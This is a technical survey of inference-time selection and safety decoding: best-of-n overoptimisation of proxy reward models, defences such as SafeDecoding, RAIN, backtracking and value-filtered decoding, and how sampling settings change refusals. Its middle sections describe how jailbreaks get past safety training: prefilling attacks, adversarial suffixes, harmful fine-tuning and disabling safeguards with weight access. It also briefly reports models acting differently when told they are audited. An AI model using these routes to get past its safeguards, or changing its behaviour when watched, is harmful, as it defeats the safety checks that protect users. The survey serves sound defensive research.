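In one experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and smaller proxies were trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. Each proxy's peak was the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with it at any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy size, 0.6 billion parameters, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

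A curve based on plain ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when noise changed about a third of the labels. With the two larger proxies and clean labels, √(ln M) fit significantly better. The evidence that returns to more data diminish sharply is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues also reweighted the 8,192 samples by e^(λ × proxy reward), which approximates the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and found the same dependence on data. This weakens the idea that selection and training have fundamentally different limits. But they did not train a language model against any of the proxies, and training can move a model far beyond what 8,192 samples contain. They also tested only the part of the formula about data, not the KL limit.

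### Errors where the answers are rare

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the answers that matter most. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), whose conclusions Sriraman and Block dispute, measures how much harm this can do. It defines the reward error ε² as the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the reference model's answers. Coverage, C, measures how rare the good answers are. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under an ideal policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the ideal policy's answers. For example, if the ideal policy returns only answers from a group that the reference model produces one time in 16, and keeps their relative frequencies, then C = 16.

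For any method, they prove that there is a case in which it falls short of such a policy by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

With C = 16 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is ¼ × √0.16, or 0.1 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. The square root, 0.4, is how wrong the reward model can be about each answer that matters if those answers are one in 16 and all the error falls on them. The average squared error is then still 0.4²/16 = 0.01. More draws cannot remove this limit, because sampling gives no information about the true reward.

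Best-of-n makes the problem worse as n grows, because it can make an overrated answer up to n times as likely. The typical error in the answers it returns can reach √(n · ε²). With ε² = 0.01, this is 0.4 for 16 draws and 1.0, the whole scale, for 100.

Best-of-n is likely to miss good answers if n is too small, and to select answers that the reward model overrates if n is too large. With the best choice of n, Huang and colleagues' upper bound on its shortfall shrinks with the cube root of C · ε², while the bound for the best possible method shrinks with the square root. Making the reward model's typical error eight times smaller would therefore reduce the bound by a factor of about four for best-of-n and eight for the best possible method. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n does come close to the optimum if the ideal policy never makes any single answer more than a moderate number of times as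 likely as the original model does.

### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues designed an alternative, inference-time pessimism, that does not get steadily worse as the number of draws increases. It replaces the exponential weights of the reward-weighted distribution with weights that rise in a straight line:

weight = max(0, (proxy reward − c) / κ)

The operator chooses κ, which sets how cautious the method is, and the program finds the cut-off c that makes the weights average 1 over the sampled answers. Suppose four answers score 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. With κ = 0.5, the cut-off is 0 and the method returns them with probabilities 0%, 25%, 30% and 45%. With κ = 0.1, the cut-off rises to 0.55 and the probabilities become 0%, 0%, 12.5% and 87.5%. As κ approaches zero, the method approaches best-of-n.

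After computing the cut-off, the program considers answers one at a time and accepts each with probability proportional to its weight. The weights rise linearly, which limits how much more likely any answer can become. With rewards between 0 and 1 and κ = 0.1, the number of draws needed is roughly 10 times a logarithmic factor. Exponential weights of the same strength could require about e¹⁰, or 22,000. Huang and colleagues also cite a proof that the ordinary reward-weighted distribution can fail to achieve the best possible guarantee whatever λ the operator chooses, so the problem also occurs outside best-of-n.

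Their bound on the method's shortfall, apart from a constant factor, is

√(C · ε²) + κ · C + ε²/κ

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. For C = 16 and ε² = 0.01, the best κ is 0.025, which makes all three terms equal to 0.4. The bound does not depend on the number of draws, so once there are enough, drawing more cannot push the result below the guaranteed level. However, operators rarely know C or ε², so they have to tune κ by trial. The same kind of penalty works during training, where an earlier method by some of the same researchers matches the theoretical limit, so selection has no special theoretical advantage over training here.

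Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The figures are changes in accuracy relative to the unaided model, with margins of about one point.

| Reward model | Size | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimism, tuned κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
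| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented the damage from the weakest reward model but gave no gain with the two largest. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned κ but fixed n at 8,192, while an operator would normally tune n as well. With OASST, best-of-n improved accuracy at first and reduced it only at larger n. Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences are small because these answers are either right or wrong, and best-of-n is already close to optimal in that case. They expect pessimism to help more on tasks such as judging whole proofs, which they did not test.

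### Stopping at the peak

An operator can also keep best-of-n and stop before it overshoots. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its proxy percentile up to the 95th, then falls in a straight line to zero at the 100th, so that the answers the reward model likes most are the worst of all. The average true quality of the selected answer is then:

| Draws (n) | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 |
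| 4 | 0.705 |
| 6 | 0.719 |
| 16 | 0.626 |
| 64 | 0.281 |

The best choice is n = 6, although only one answer in 20 is overrated. Khalaf and colleagues call the best setting the hacking threshold. Because increasing n steadily shifts probability toward answers with higher proxy scores, they conclude that average true reward must always rise, always fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The threshold would then be easy to find, because there is at most one peak and a search that reaches it could stop there.

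They claim this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the only good answers lie between the 80th and 90th percentiles of the reward model's ranking and between the 99.98th and 99.99th. Quality then has two peaks, because best-of-6 returns a good answer 27% of the time, best-of-100 about 1%, and best-of-7,000 about 25%. The result holds for best-of-n if quality rises once and falls once along the ranking. Average quality then cannot cross any given level more than twice, and a second peak would require at least three crossings. Many reward models may behave this way, but an operator should check a wide range of n before trusting a peak.

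Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the threshold, HedgeTune, needs a proxy score and a true score for each answer in a sample. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and looks for the setting at which a small increase would no longer change average true reward. For best-of-n, this is where

average over all percentiles u of [ true reward(u) × (1 + n·ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ ] = 0

The factor 1 + n·ln u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 6 this is the 85th percentile, so raising n helps only if answers above it are still good enough to justify making them more common. For soft best-of-n, the corresponding test is whether higher-scoring answers are still better among those the method currently returns. HedgeTune chooses λ so that the correlation between score and quality among those answers is zero.

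Best-of-Poisson allows finer control than best-of-n by randomising the number of answers drawn. It draws one answer plus a random number of extra answers from a Poisson distribution, whose average μ need not be a whole number. With μ = 3 it draws four answers on average, but 5% of the time it draws only one. Even the lowest-ranked answers therefore keep about 5% of their original probability, whereas best-of-4 almost eliminates them. Khalaf and colleagues find that when proxy scores are evenly spread, best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the reward-weighted distribution to reach the same average proxy reward. It can still overshoot if the proxy is wrong, just as best-of-n can.

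### Experiments with a noisy reward model

Khalaf and colleagues first tried these methods on 60,000 summaries that a small Pythia model generated for a single prompt. They made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the highest-scoring summaries, where they reversed the order. With the top 5% reversed and roughly 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

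A more realistic test used 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, generated by a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true scores. The researchers trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between annotators. They repeated each run with four random seeds.

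In some runs with noisy labels, true reward rose and then fell as n increased. Best-of-n with the right n and best-of-Poisson with the right μ both reached the peak, and soft best-of-n with a tuned λ stayed at the peak as the number of candidates grew further. In other runs, the reward model's scores conflicted with the true reward from the start. The best setting in those runs was λ = 0, which ignores the reward model and returns an ordinary sample.

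All of this tuning requires some true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with a stronger reward model or an AI judge that would be too expensive to run on every answer. Any errors in the judge's scores will carry over to the calibration. If the judge also overrates long answers, for example, HedgeTune will treat them as real improvements and set n too high. An operator who retrains the reward model on more comparisons would also need to recalibrate, since Aouad and colleagues' results suggest that the peak moves with the amount of data.

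If the calibration is wrong, the operator can reduce n for the next question, but a developer who has trained too far must return to an earlier version of the model or train again.

### What would settle the comparison

A decisive experiment would train a current language model with reinforcement learning and run selection on the original model, using the same reward model for both. That reward model should learn from human comparisons, and different people should judge the final answers. The researchers would use separate calibration data to choose the best point to stop training and the best value of n. They would then report human ratings against proxy score and total computation.

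The experiment should also vary the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and include a version where the developer updates the reward model during policy training. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and policy training among their next steps. If the trained model's human rating peaked clearly higher than selection's, as the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiment suggest it would, critics of selection would be right about its ceiling. If the peaks were equal, the choice would depend mainly on cost and on how easily each method can be corrected.

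## Blocking harmful answers during generation

Safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions on harmful answers to 330 dangerous requests. The KL divergence between each chat model and its base model was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

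Advocates of inference-time safety argue that a decoding method can keep working on the later tokens of an answer, where training has little effect. In the thesis *Steering Generative AI on the Fly*, Ghosal adds that trained models are "static policies" that cannot adapt to attacks missing from their training. Defenders of training reply that developers can train models on the later tokens too.

### Why refusals are shallow

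The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to the dangerous requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening prevented most harmful answers even in models with no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when Qi and colleagues made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening lowered the rate for Gemma from 85.4% to 1.0%.

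Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training mainly affects the opening of an answer. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores only the answers the model produces, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise.

Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful first token from 50% to 0.1%, but the rest of the harmful answer still follows that token 90% of the time. The probability of the whole answer falls from 45% to 0.09%, so the model looks very safe in a test. But if the harmful opening is already in place, the model still completes the answer 90% of the time. Prefilling attacks exploit this weakness by supplying the opening.

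Qi and colleagues then trained the chat model further on 256 recovery examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests so that the model would stay useful. The table gives the share of prefilling attacks that succeeded:

| Length of the supplied opening | Original chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
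| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Adversarial-suffix attacks, which add optimised text to the request, were harder to stop and still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training method suppressed harmful tokens between positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. Shallow safety therefore seems to come from the usual training recipe, and developers can partly correct it with different training.

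### Shifting the first two tokens

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *SafeDecoding* that even when a jailbreak (a prompt built to get past safety training) makes "Sure" the most likely first word, words such as "Sorry" remain among the likely candidates. Their defence raises the probability of those words.

The operator first makes a safer copy of the model. Xu and colleagues had the model answer 36 harmful requests, kept the answers that GPT-4 recognised as refusals, and fine-tuned the copy on them. During generation, the program lists the most likely next tokens under each model and lengthens both lists until they share at least five. It then gives each shared token x the score

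p(x) + α · (p_safe(x) − p(x))

where p is the original model's probability, p_safe is the copy's and α is 3, and rescales the scores to sum to one. The original model writes alone from the third token onwards. DExperts also adds the difference between models, but it works on logits and does so for the whole answer.

Suppose the original model gives "Sure", "Sorry" and "As" probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and the safer copy gives them 45%, 35% and 20%. Adding three times the difference to the original probabilities gives 15%, 65% and 20%. "Sorry" is now the most likely opening, although "Sure" would still have been the most likely if the safer copy had been used alone.

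The following averages over six kinds of jailbreak come from the paper's individual results. Vicuna is an open chat model with weak safety training.

| Measure | Vicuna 7B, undefended | Vicuna 7B, defended | Llama 2 7B Chat, undefended | Llama 2 7B Chat, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 83% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 6.70 | 6.63 | 6.38 | 6.07 |
| Time per token, relative | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

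Even with a safety reminder in the system prompt, 57% of the attacks on Vicuna succeeded. MT-Bench also gives an indirect check on over-refusal, because its requests are harmless. Another defence, which had the model inspect its own finished answers, cut Llama 2's score to 1.31, while SafeDecoding caused no comparable drop. Xu and colleagues attribute the low score to the other defence misclassifying harmless answers as harmful.

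The success rates come from a program that looks for refusal phrases, so an answer that refuses and then complies counts as safe. Xu and colleagues found that the model did this in 31 of 250 responses. GPT-4's average harm rating for Vicuna's answers also fell, from 4.3 out of 5 to 1.2, so the improvement is real. But a defence that acts on only the first two tokens can miss harmful text that follows a refusal.

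*Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) tested SafeDecoding on requests for adult content and found that it kept a model helpful but made it only slightly safer, even with the original settings.

### Rewinding an answer

RAIN, short for Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference, can correct an answer at any point and needs no safer copy. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, rely on a frozen model's ability to judge its own text. The model proposes several short continuations, and the program explores one of them. It then asks the model, as a multiple-choice question, whether the text so far is harmful. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1, and the program asks again with the options swapped, in case the model prefers one label. It then returns to the starting point and explores again. Each time, it picks the continuation with the highest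 value of

v + p · √N / (1 + n)

Here v is the continuation's average score so far, p is its probability under the model, n is the number of times the program has explored it, and N is the total number of explorations at that point. The paper also gives the second term an adjustable weight. If the program explores two continuations once each, and they have probabilities of 70% and 30% and scores of −1 and +1, their values are −0.5 and 1.2, so it explores the less likely one next. After enough rounds, the continuations it has explored most become the most likely to enter the answer.

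RAIN raised LLaMA 30B's share of harmless answers from 82% to 97% on a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and left the share of helpful answers unchanged. Smaller models became somewhat less helpful. RAIN is slower than ordinary generation because the model writes and judges many passages that never reach the user. Li and colleagues report that the relative slowdown shrinks as models get larger, and that RAIN is much more efficient than regenerating whole answers until one passes.

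RAIN's weak point is that the model judges its own answers, so an attack that misleads it about a request may also mislead it about the answer. There is some evidence that a model's hidden states contain information about harm that its answers don't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examining the hidden states there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as they got longer, and the hidden states at the inserted marker separated them much more clearly than those at the last word the model had written.

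*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) trained the model itself to produce a special reset token when its answer turns harmful, and then to start again. The program deletes everything up to the reset before the user receives the answer. The model learns during training when to reset, but the deletion happens at inference time.

In the first stage of training, the model sees a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, and learns to continue with a reset and a safe reply. This stage doesn't reward the harmful beginning, because that would make the model more likely to produce it. In the second stage, DPO teaches the model to prefer a harmful start followed by a reset over a complete harmful answer, and a safe answer over one with a needless reset. Only the second stage made much difference.

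| Model, after DPO | Harmful answers, no reset | Harmful answers, with reset | MT-Bench, no reset | MT-Bench, with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.20 | 4.96 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.2% | 1.5% | 6.68 | 7.12 |

These figures cover 1,033 harmful prompts. The Llama model reset on about half of them, but the version without resets gave harmful answers to only one in twenty, so the resets must often have discarded safe text. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. On the harmful prompts, users waited an average of one second longer for the first useful word, and the system produced 12% less useful text per second. Subtracting 5 from the reset token's logit, which divides its odds by about 150, removed most of the delay and kept the model about as safe. Subtracting 20 doubled the rate of harmful answers.

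Restarting a long answer because of one harmful sentence wastes the acceptable text before it. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore trains the model to return to a chosen point and replace only what follows, and lets the operator adjust the backtracking rate for each safety policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the type of violation and then specifies how far to step back, so it does not have to repeat the faulty passage.

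### Intervening only when an answer is likely to be unsafe

Most decoding defences also alter answers that would have been safe anyway. Controlled Decoding, for example, adjusts the probabilities of all the tokens it considers. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) replaces this adjustment with a cut-off. A small network reads the model's hidden states and estimates V, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model continues unaided. The program draws a token as usual and accepts it if V is at least a threshold c. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest V if none does.

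The threshold limits how often the filter changes safe answers. Suppose that 10% of the model's answers to a prompt would be unsafe and that c is 0.5. When V drops below 0.5, the answer is at least as likely to end badly as well. Among all the answers that ever reach this point, the safe ones therefore cannot outnumber the unsafe ones, which make up at most 10% of all answers. The filter thus disturbs at most 10 of every 90 safe answers, or 11%. In general, if a share p of the answers would be safe, the limit is

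c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

For the same prompt, the limit is 2.8% with c = 0.2 and 44% with c = 0.8.

This argument requires exact values of V, and the network only estimates them. Einbinder and colleagues therefore run the network on a sample of safe answers, record the lowest estimate in each, and set c so that at most a chosen share α of these lowest estimates fall below it. The limit α holds however poor the estimates are, as long as the safe answers in real use resemble the sample. A poor network leads to a lower c and weaker protection.

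With HH-RLHF prompts, where 84% of the unfiltered model's answers were harmless, the results were:

| Permitted share of needless interventions (α) | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Answers left identical | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
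| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

The strictest limit on needless interventions did not improve safety. At α = 45%, harmful answers fell from 16% to 6.5%, and generation was about 10% slower than at α = 5%. The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret, because the AI judge counted an answer as helpful if it complied with a harmful request and as unhelpful if it refused on moral grounds. A needless intervention may also change only the wording of an answer, so it does not always cause a needless refusal.

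Controlled Decoding, using the same value network, reached 90.5% harmless answers on these prompts, compared with 93.5% for the filter at α = 45%. On another dataset, the figures were 79.5% and 93.5%. The same AI model labelled the training data and judged the results, which favours any method that learns to match its labels, although the researchers agreed with it on 256 of 280 examples. In some of the paper's examples, the filter turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. None of the tests involved an attacker.

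### Guarantees and extra computation

The limit Einbinder and colleagues prove applies to needless interventions. For harm, they prove that filtering never makes a model less safe on average, but only if V is exact. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for the stronger result of safe answers with a probability approaching one. They treat generation as a series of decisions under a constraint and add a safety state, which tracks how the answer stands against that constraint. The formal guarantee applies to a solution of this decision problem and, like any such guarantee, depends on how good the underlying measure of safety is. Their practical version, InferenceGuard, also beat other inference-time methods in their tests.

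*Saffron-1* (2025) found that, with the same computation, elaborate search methods that work well for reasoning problems were less effective than plain best-of-n at making answers safe, because they call the reward model so often. It proposes a new kind of reward model, trained on token-level safety data and meant to need fewer calls.

Operators of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can also give the model more time to reason. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. In many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as reasoning time grew, although the researchers had not trained the models against those attacks. They also report important exceptions, including settings where more reasoning did not help.

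*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains in smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the attacker had access to the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. The benefit therefore depends partly on whether the operator can keep the reasoning private, which is impossible when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

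Extra reasoning time also helps more when training has already made a model robust, according to experiments in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025). The paper proposes that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the training data. Light fine-tuning on attacked data may therefore be the most efficient way to increase the benefit of reasoning time. Ghosal's SafeThink steers only the first one to three reasoning steps and cuts attack success by up to 63%, which suggests that early intervention matters in reasoning as well as in ordinary answers.

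### Attackers who adapt and operators who opt out

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, not from attackers who know the defence and look for its gaps. Xu and colleagues expect people to develop attacks aimed at SafeDecoding, and suggest varying its settings at random to make such attacks harder. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack designed to break backtracking, and report that their model remained safer than the one without resets. This is limited evidence, because it is a single attack from the team that built the defence. SafeDecoding also shares the weakness that Qi and colleagues found in safety training, because both depend on the opening of the answer.

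Anyone with the weights can run the model without the safer copy, the self-evaluation or the value filter, and can turn off resets with the same setting an operator would use to make them rarer. Users of a hosted service can't do this, so the safeguards last as long as the company keeps them running.

Safety training is also easy to undo with access to the weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and its compliance with dangerous requests rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. Recovery training reduced this vulnerability in several cases but did not remove it. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety. After training on a dataset of summaries, the same model complied with 23.4% of the dangerous requests, while Gemma's compliance rate barely changed.

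A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can limit the loss of safety. Qi and colleagues penalised large changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning. After an attack with harmful examples, the model complied with 4.6% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. In the summary task, the penalty held compliance to 3.2% with little loss of quality. It doesn't protect against people who fine-tune the model themselves, since they can leave it out.

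### A test that would settle the dispute

No experiment described here tests deep safety training and a decoding defence against the same attacks. Researchers could build four versions of one current base model, using either ordinary safety training or recovery training, each with and without a decoding defence. They would adjust each version to refuse the same small share of harmless requests, because a model can be made safe simply by refusing everything. Independent teams who know exactly how each version works would then attack it with equal time and numbers of queries, and people would judge how harmful the answers are. The researchers would also report each version's helpfulness and delay.

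The teams should attack the models first through an ordinary chat interface, then through one that lets them write the opening of an answer, and finally with access to the weights. If the decoding defence stopped more attacks than recovery training did through the two interfaces, its advocates would be right about hosted services. If a model with both defences did clearly better than a model with either alone, there would be no need to choose between them. With access to the weights, the teams should measure how much data and computation an attacker needs to restore harmful behaviour. The decoding defence adds nothing there, so the question would be whether recovery training increases those requirements enough to matter.

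## How sampling settings change safety behaviour

Safety training sets the probability that a model refuses a request, but each response is sampled at random, so the same model can refuse once and comply the next time. Researchers found in 2023 that changing the decoding settings could weaken refusals in open models, and later work has measured how much refusals vary under ordinary settings.

### Why refusals vary

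Because safety training mainly affects the opening of an answer, a simple case with only two possible openings, a refusal and a compliant one, captures much of the effect. The table shows the probability of the compliant opening for three invented requests:

| Request | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model nearly always refuses | 0% | 0.3% | 5% | 12% |
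| Model usually refuses | 0% | 16% | 30% | 36% |
| Model usually complies | 100% | 69% | 60% | 57% |

A lower temperature helps with the first two requests but makes the third more dangerous. At temperature 1, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 would remove the compliant opening for the first request, because refusal alone has 95% of the probability. It would change nothing for the other two. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), operators almost always combine temperature with top-p or a similar cut-off. The random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines which opening the program draws but does not change the probabilities.

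### How often decisions flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from the public test sets AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, with top-p switched off. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

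The paper's Safety Stability Index is the share of the 20 answers that have the most common label. If a model refuses twice, answers partially 11 times and complies seven times, the index is 11/20, or 0.55. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. Larsen also counted flips among the five seeds at each temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
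|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

More than half of the requests that flipped moved only between a refusal and a partial answer, so counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average flip rate over all 20 runs from 24.9% to 11.4%. Flips were also more common where the rules are unclear. Of 112 requests that involved copyright, 89% had an index below 0.8, compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm.

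The flips at temperature 0 occur even though greedy decoding should give the same answer every time. One cause is that GPU rounding varies slightly from run to run. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen and so alter the rest of the answer. All five greedy answers were identical for 73.4% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% of requests to Qwen2.5 7B.

The judge also causes some flips. For nine requests, Qwen2.5 7B gave five identical answers and the judge still labelled them differently, so at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge alone. The judge may have caused more, because this check covers only requests with identical answers. Larsen left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, but lowering it might not remove the noise. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that AI safety judges contradict themselves even at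 temperature zero, partly because the server runs different code depending on how it groups incoming requests. According to the paper, such small differences change a verdict only when the judge finds the two options nearly equal.

Judge errors do not explain most of the flipping. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers of two of the models. When he kept only the answers that both judges labelled the same way, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. No human checked the labels.

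### Whether higher temperatures cause more harm

A less consistent model is not necessarily more harmful on average. In Larsen's tests, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of answers, though he suggests some answers at that temperature may simply have been less coherent.

Other studies disagree about the direction of the effect. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models became less safe as temperature rose, while top-p made little difference. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, the share of requests with five safe answers out of five fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2.

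Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that failure rates for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3N changed little as temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, while the rate for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% to 3%. But Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure, and 6.1% of GPT-OSS's answers were gibberish at temperature 0, compared with 1.3% that were harmful. The improvement may therefore come mostly from a drop in gibberish, which greedy decoding is prone to produce.

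The studies support lowering the temperature to make a model more predictable. They do not show that this makes every model safer, so an operator would have to measure the effect on the model in use.

### Truthfulness and other behaviours

Lowering the temperature makes a model's mistakes more consistent. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists greedy decoding and low temperatures among the causes of false statements, because they favour the associations that were strongest in training.

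Raising the temperature does not reliably correct a model's confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly with high confidence and sampled ten new answers to each. At temperatures up to 0.5, between 82% and 86% of the new answers repeated the same false name or fact. At 0.7, 68% did so for a Mistral model and 72% for a Qwen model, and fewer than 7.1% of answers were correct. At 1.0, the models repeated the false answer less often, but their text became incoherent instead of accurate.

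Best-of-n would also struggle with such questions. At a temperature of 0.7, about 11 of 16 draws would repeat the same error, and the reward model would have to recognise a rare correct answer among the rest, if there was one.

Adjusting sampling settings also does not make a model behave randomly on request. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) asked models to draw numbers from a stated distribution, such as a bell curve. The numbers did not fit the distribution at any usual setting of temperature, top-p or top-k. High temperatures brought them closer, but at extreme temperatures the models often failed to give a number in the required format.

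### What a single answer can miss

If a model has a 1% chance of answering a request unsafely, a test that draws one answer will miss the problem 99% of the time. In 100 draws, at least one unsafe answer appears 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Chance that an answer is unsafe | Seen in 1 draw | Seen in 10 draws | Seen in 100 draws | Seen in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
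| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Finding no unsafe answers in 100 draws is therefore weak evidence of safety. The true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would pass this test about 5% of the time.

Sampling one answer to each of many harmful requests gives a fair estimate of the average rate of unsafe answers, provided the tester uses the temperature that users will get. It doesn't show how the risk is spread across requests. Suppose one model answers every harmful request unsafely 1% of the time, while another always answers the same 1% of requests unsafely and never fails on the rest. Both would score 1%, but someone who tried each request 100 times would get at least one unsafe answer to about 63% of the requests from the first model and to 1% from the second.

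Real models fall between these extremes. Jiang and colleagues gave Moonshot's reasoning model Kimi k1.5 60 harmful requests and sampled five answers to each, of which 72.7% were safe overall. If every request had carried the same risk, all five answers would have been safe for about 20% of requests. The actual figure was 41.7%, so the unsafe answers were concentrated on particular requests.

Testing with greedy decoding is worse than drawing a single sample, because it shows only the model's most likely answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a prompt that looked safe under greedy decoding but produced harmful text in 3 of 16 samples. It also reports that telling a model a safety team is auditing it often changes the rate of harmful samples much more than it changes the most likely answer.

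The largest test of this kind comes from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models. They compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0, and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
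|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

At this scale, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as harmful through these errors alone. The low figure for Olmo 3 suggests the judge was much more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges make mistakes.

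Since 10,000 draws per request is too many for routine testing, they also propose a shortcut based on importance sampling, which soft best-of-n uses too. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its hidden states, sample from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to give it. If the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and each of these answers is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the original model's risk is 0.5 / 5,000, or 0.01%. In this example, 500 answers from the unsafe version would include about 250 harmful ones to base the estimate on, whereas 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including none.

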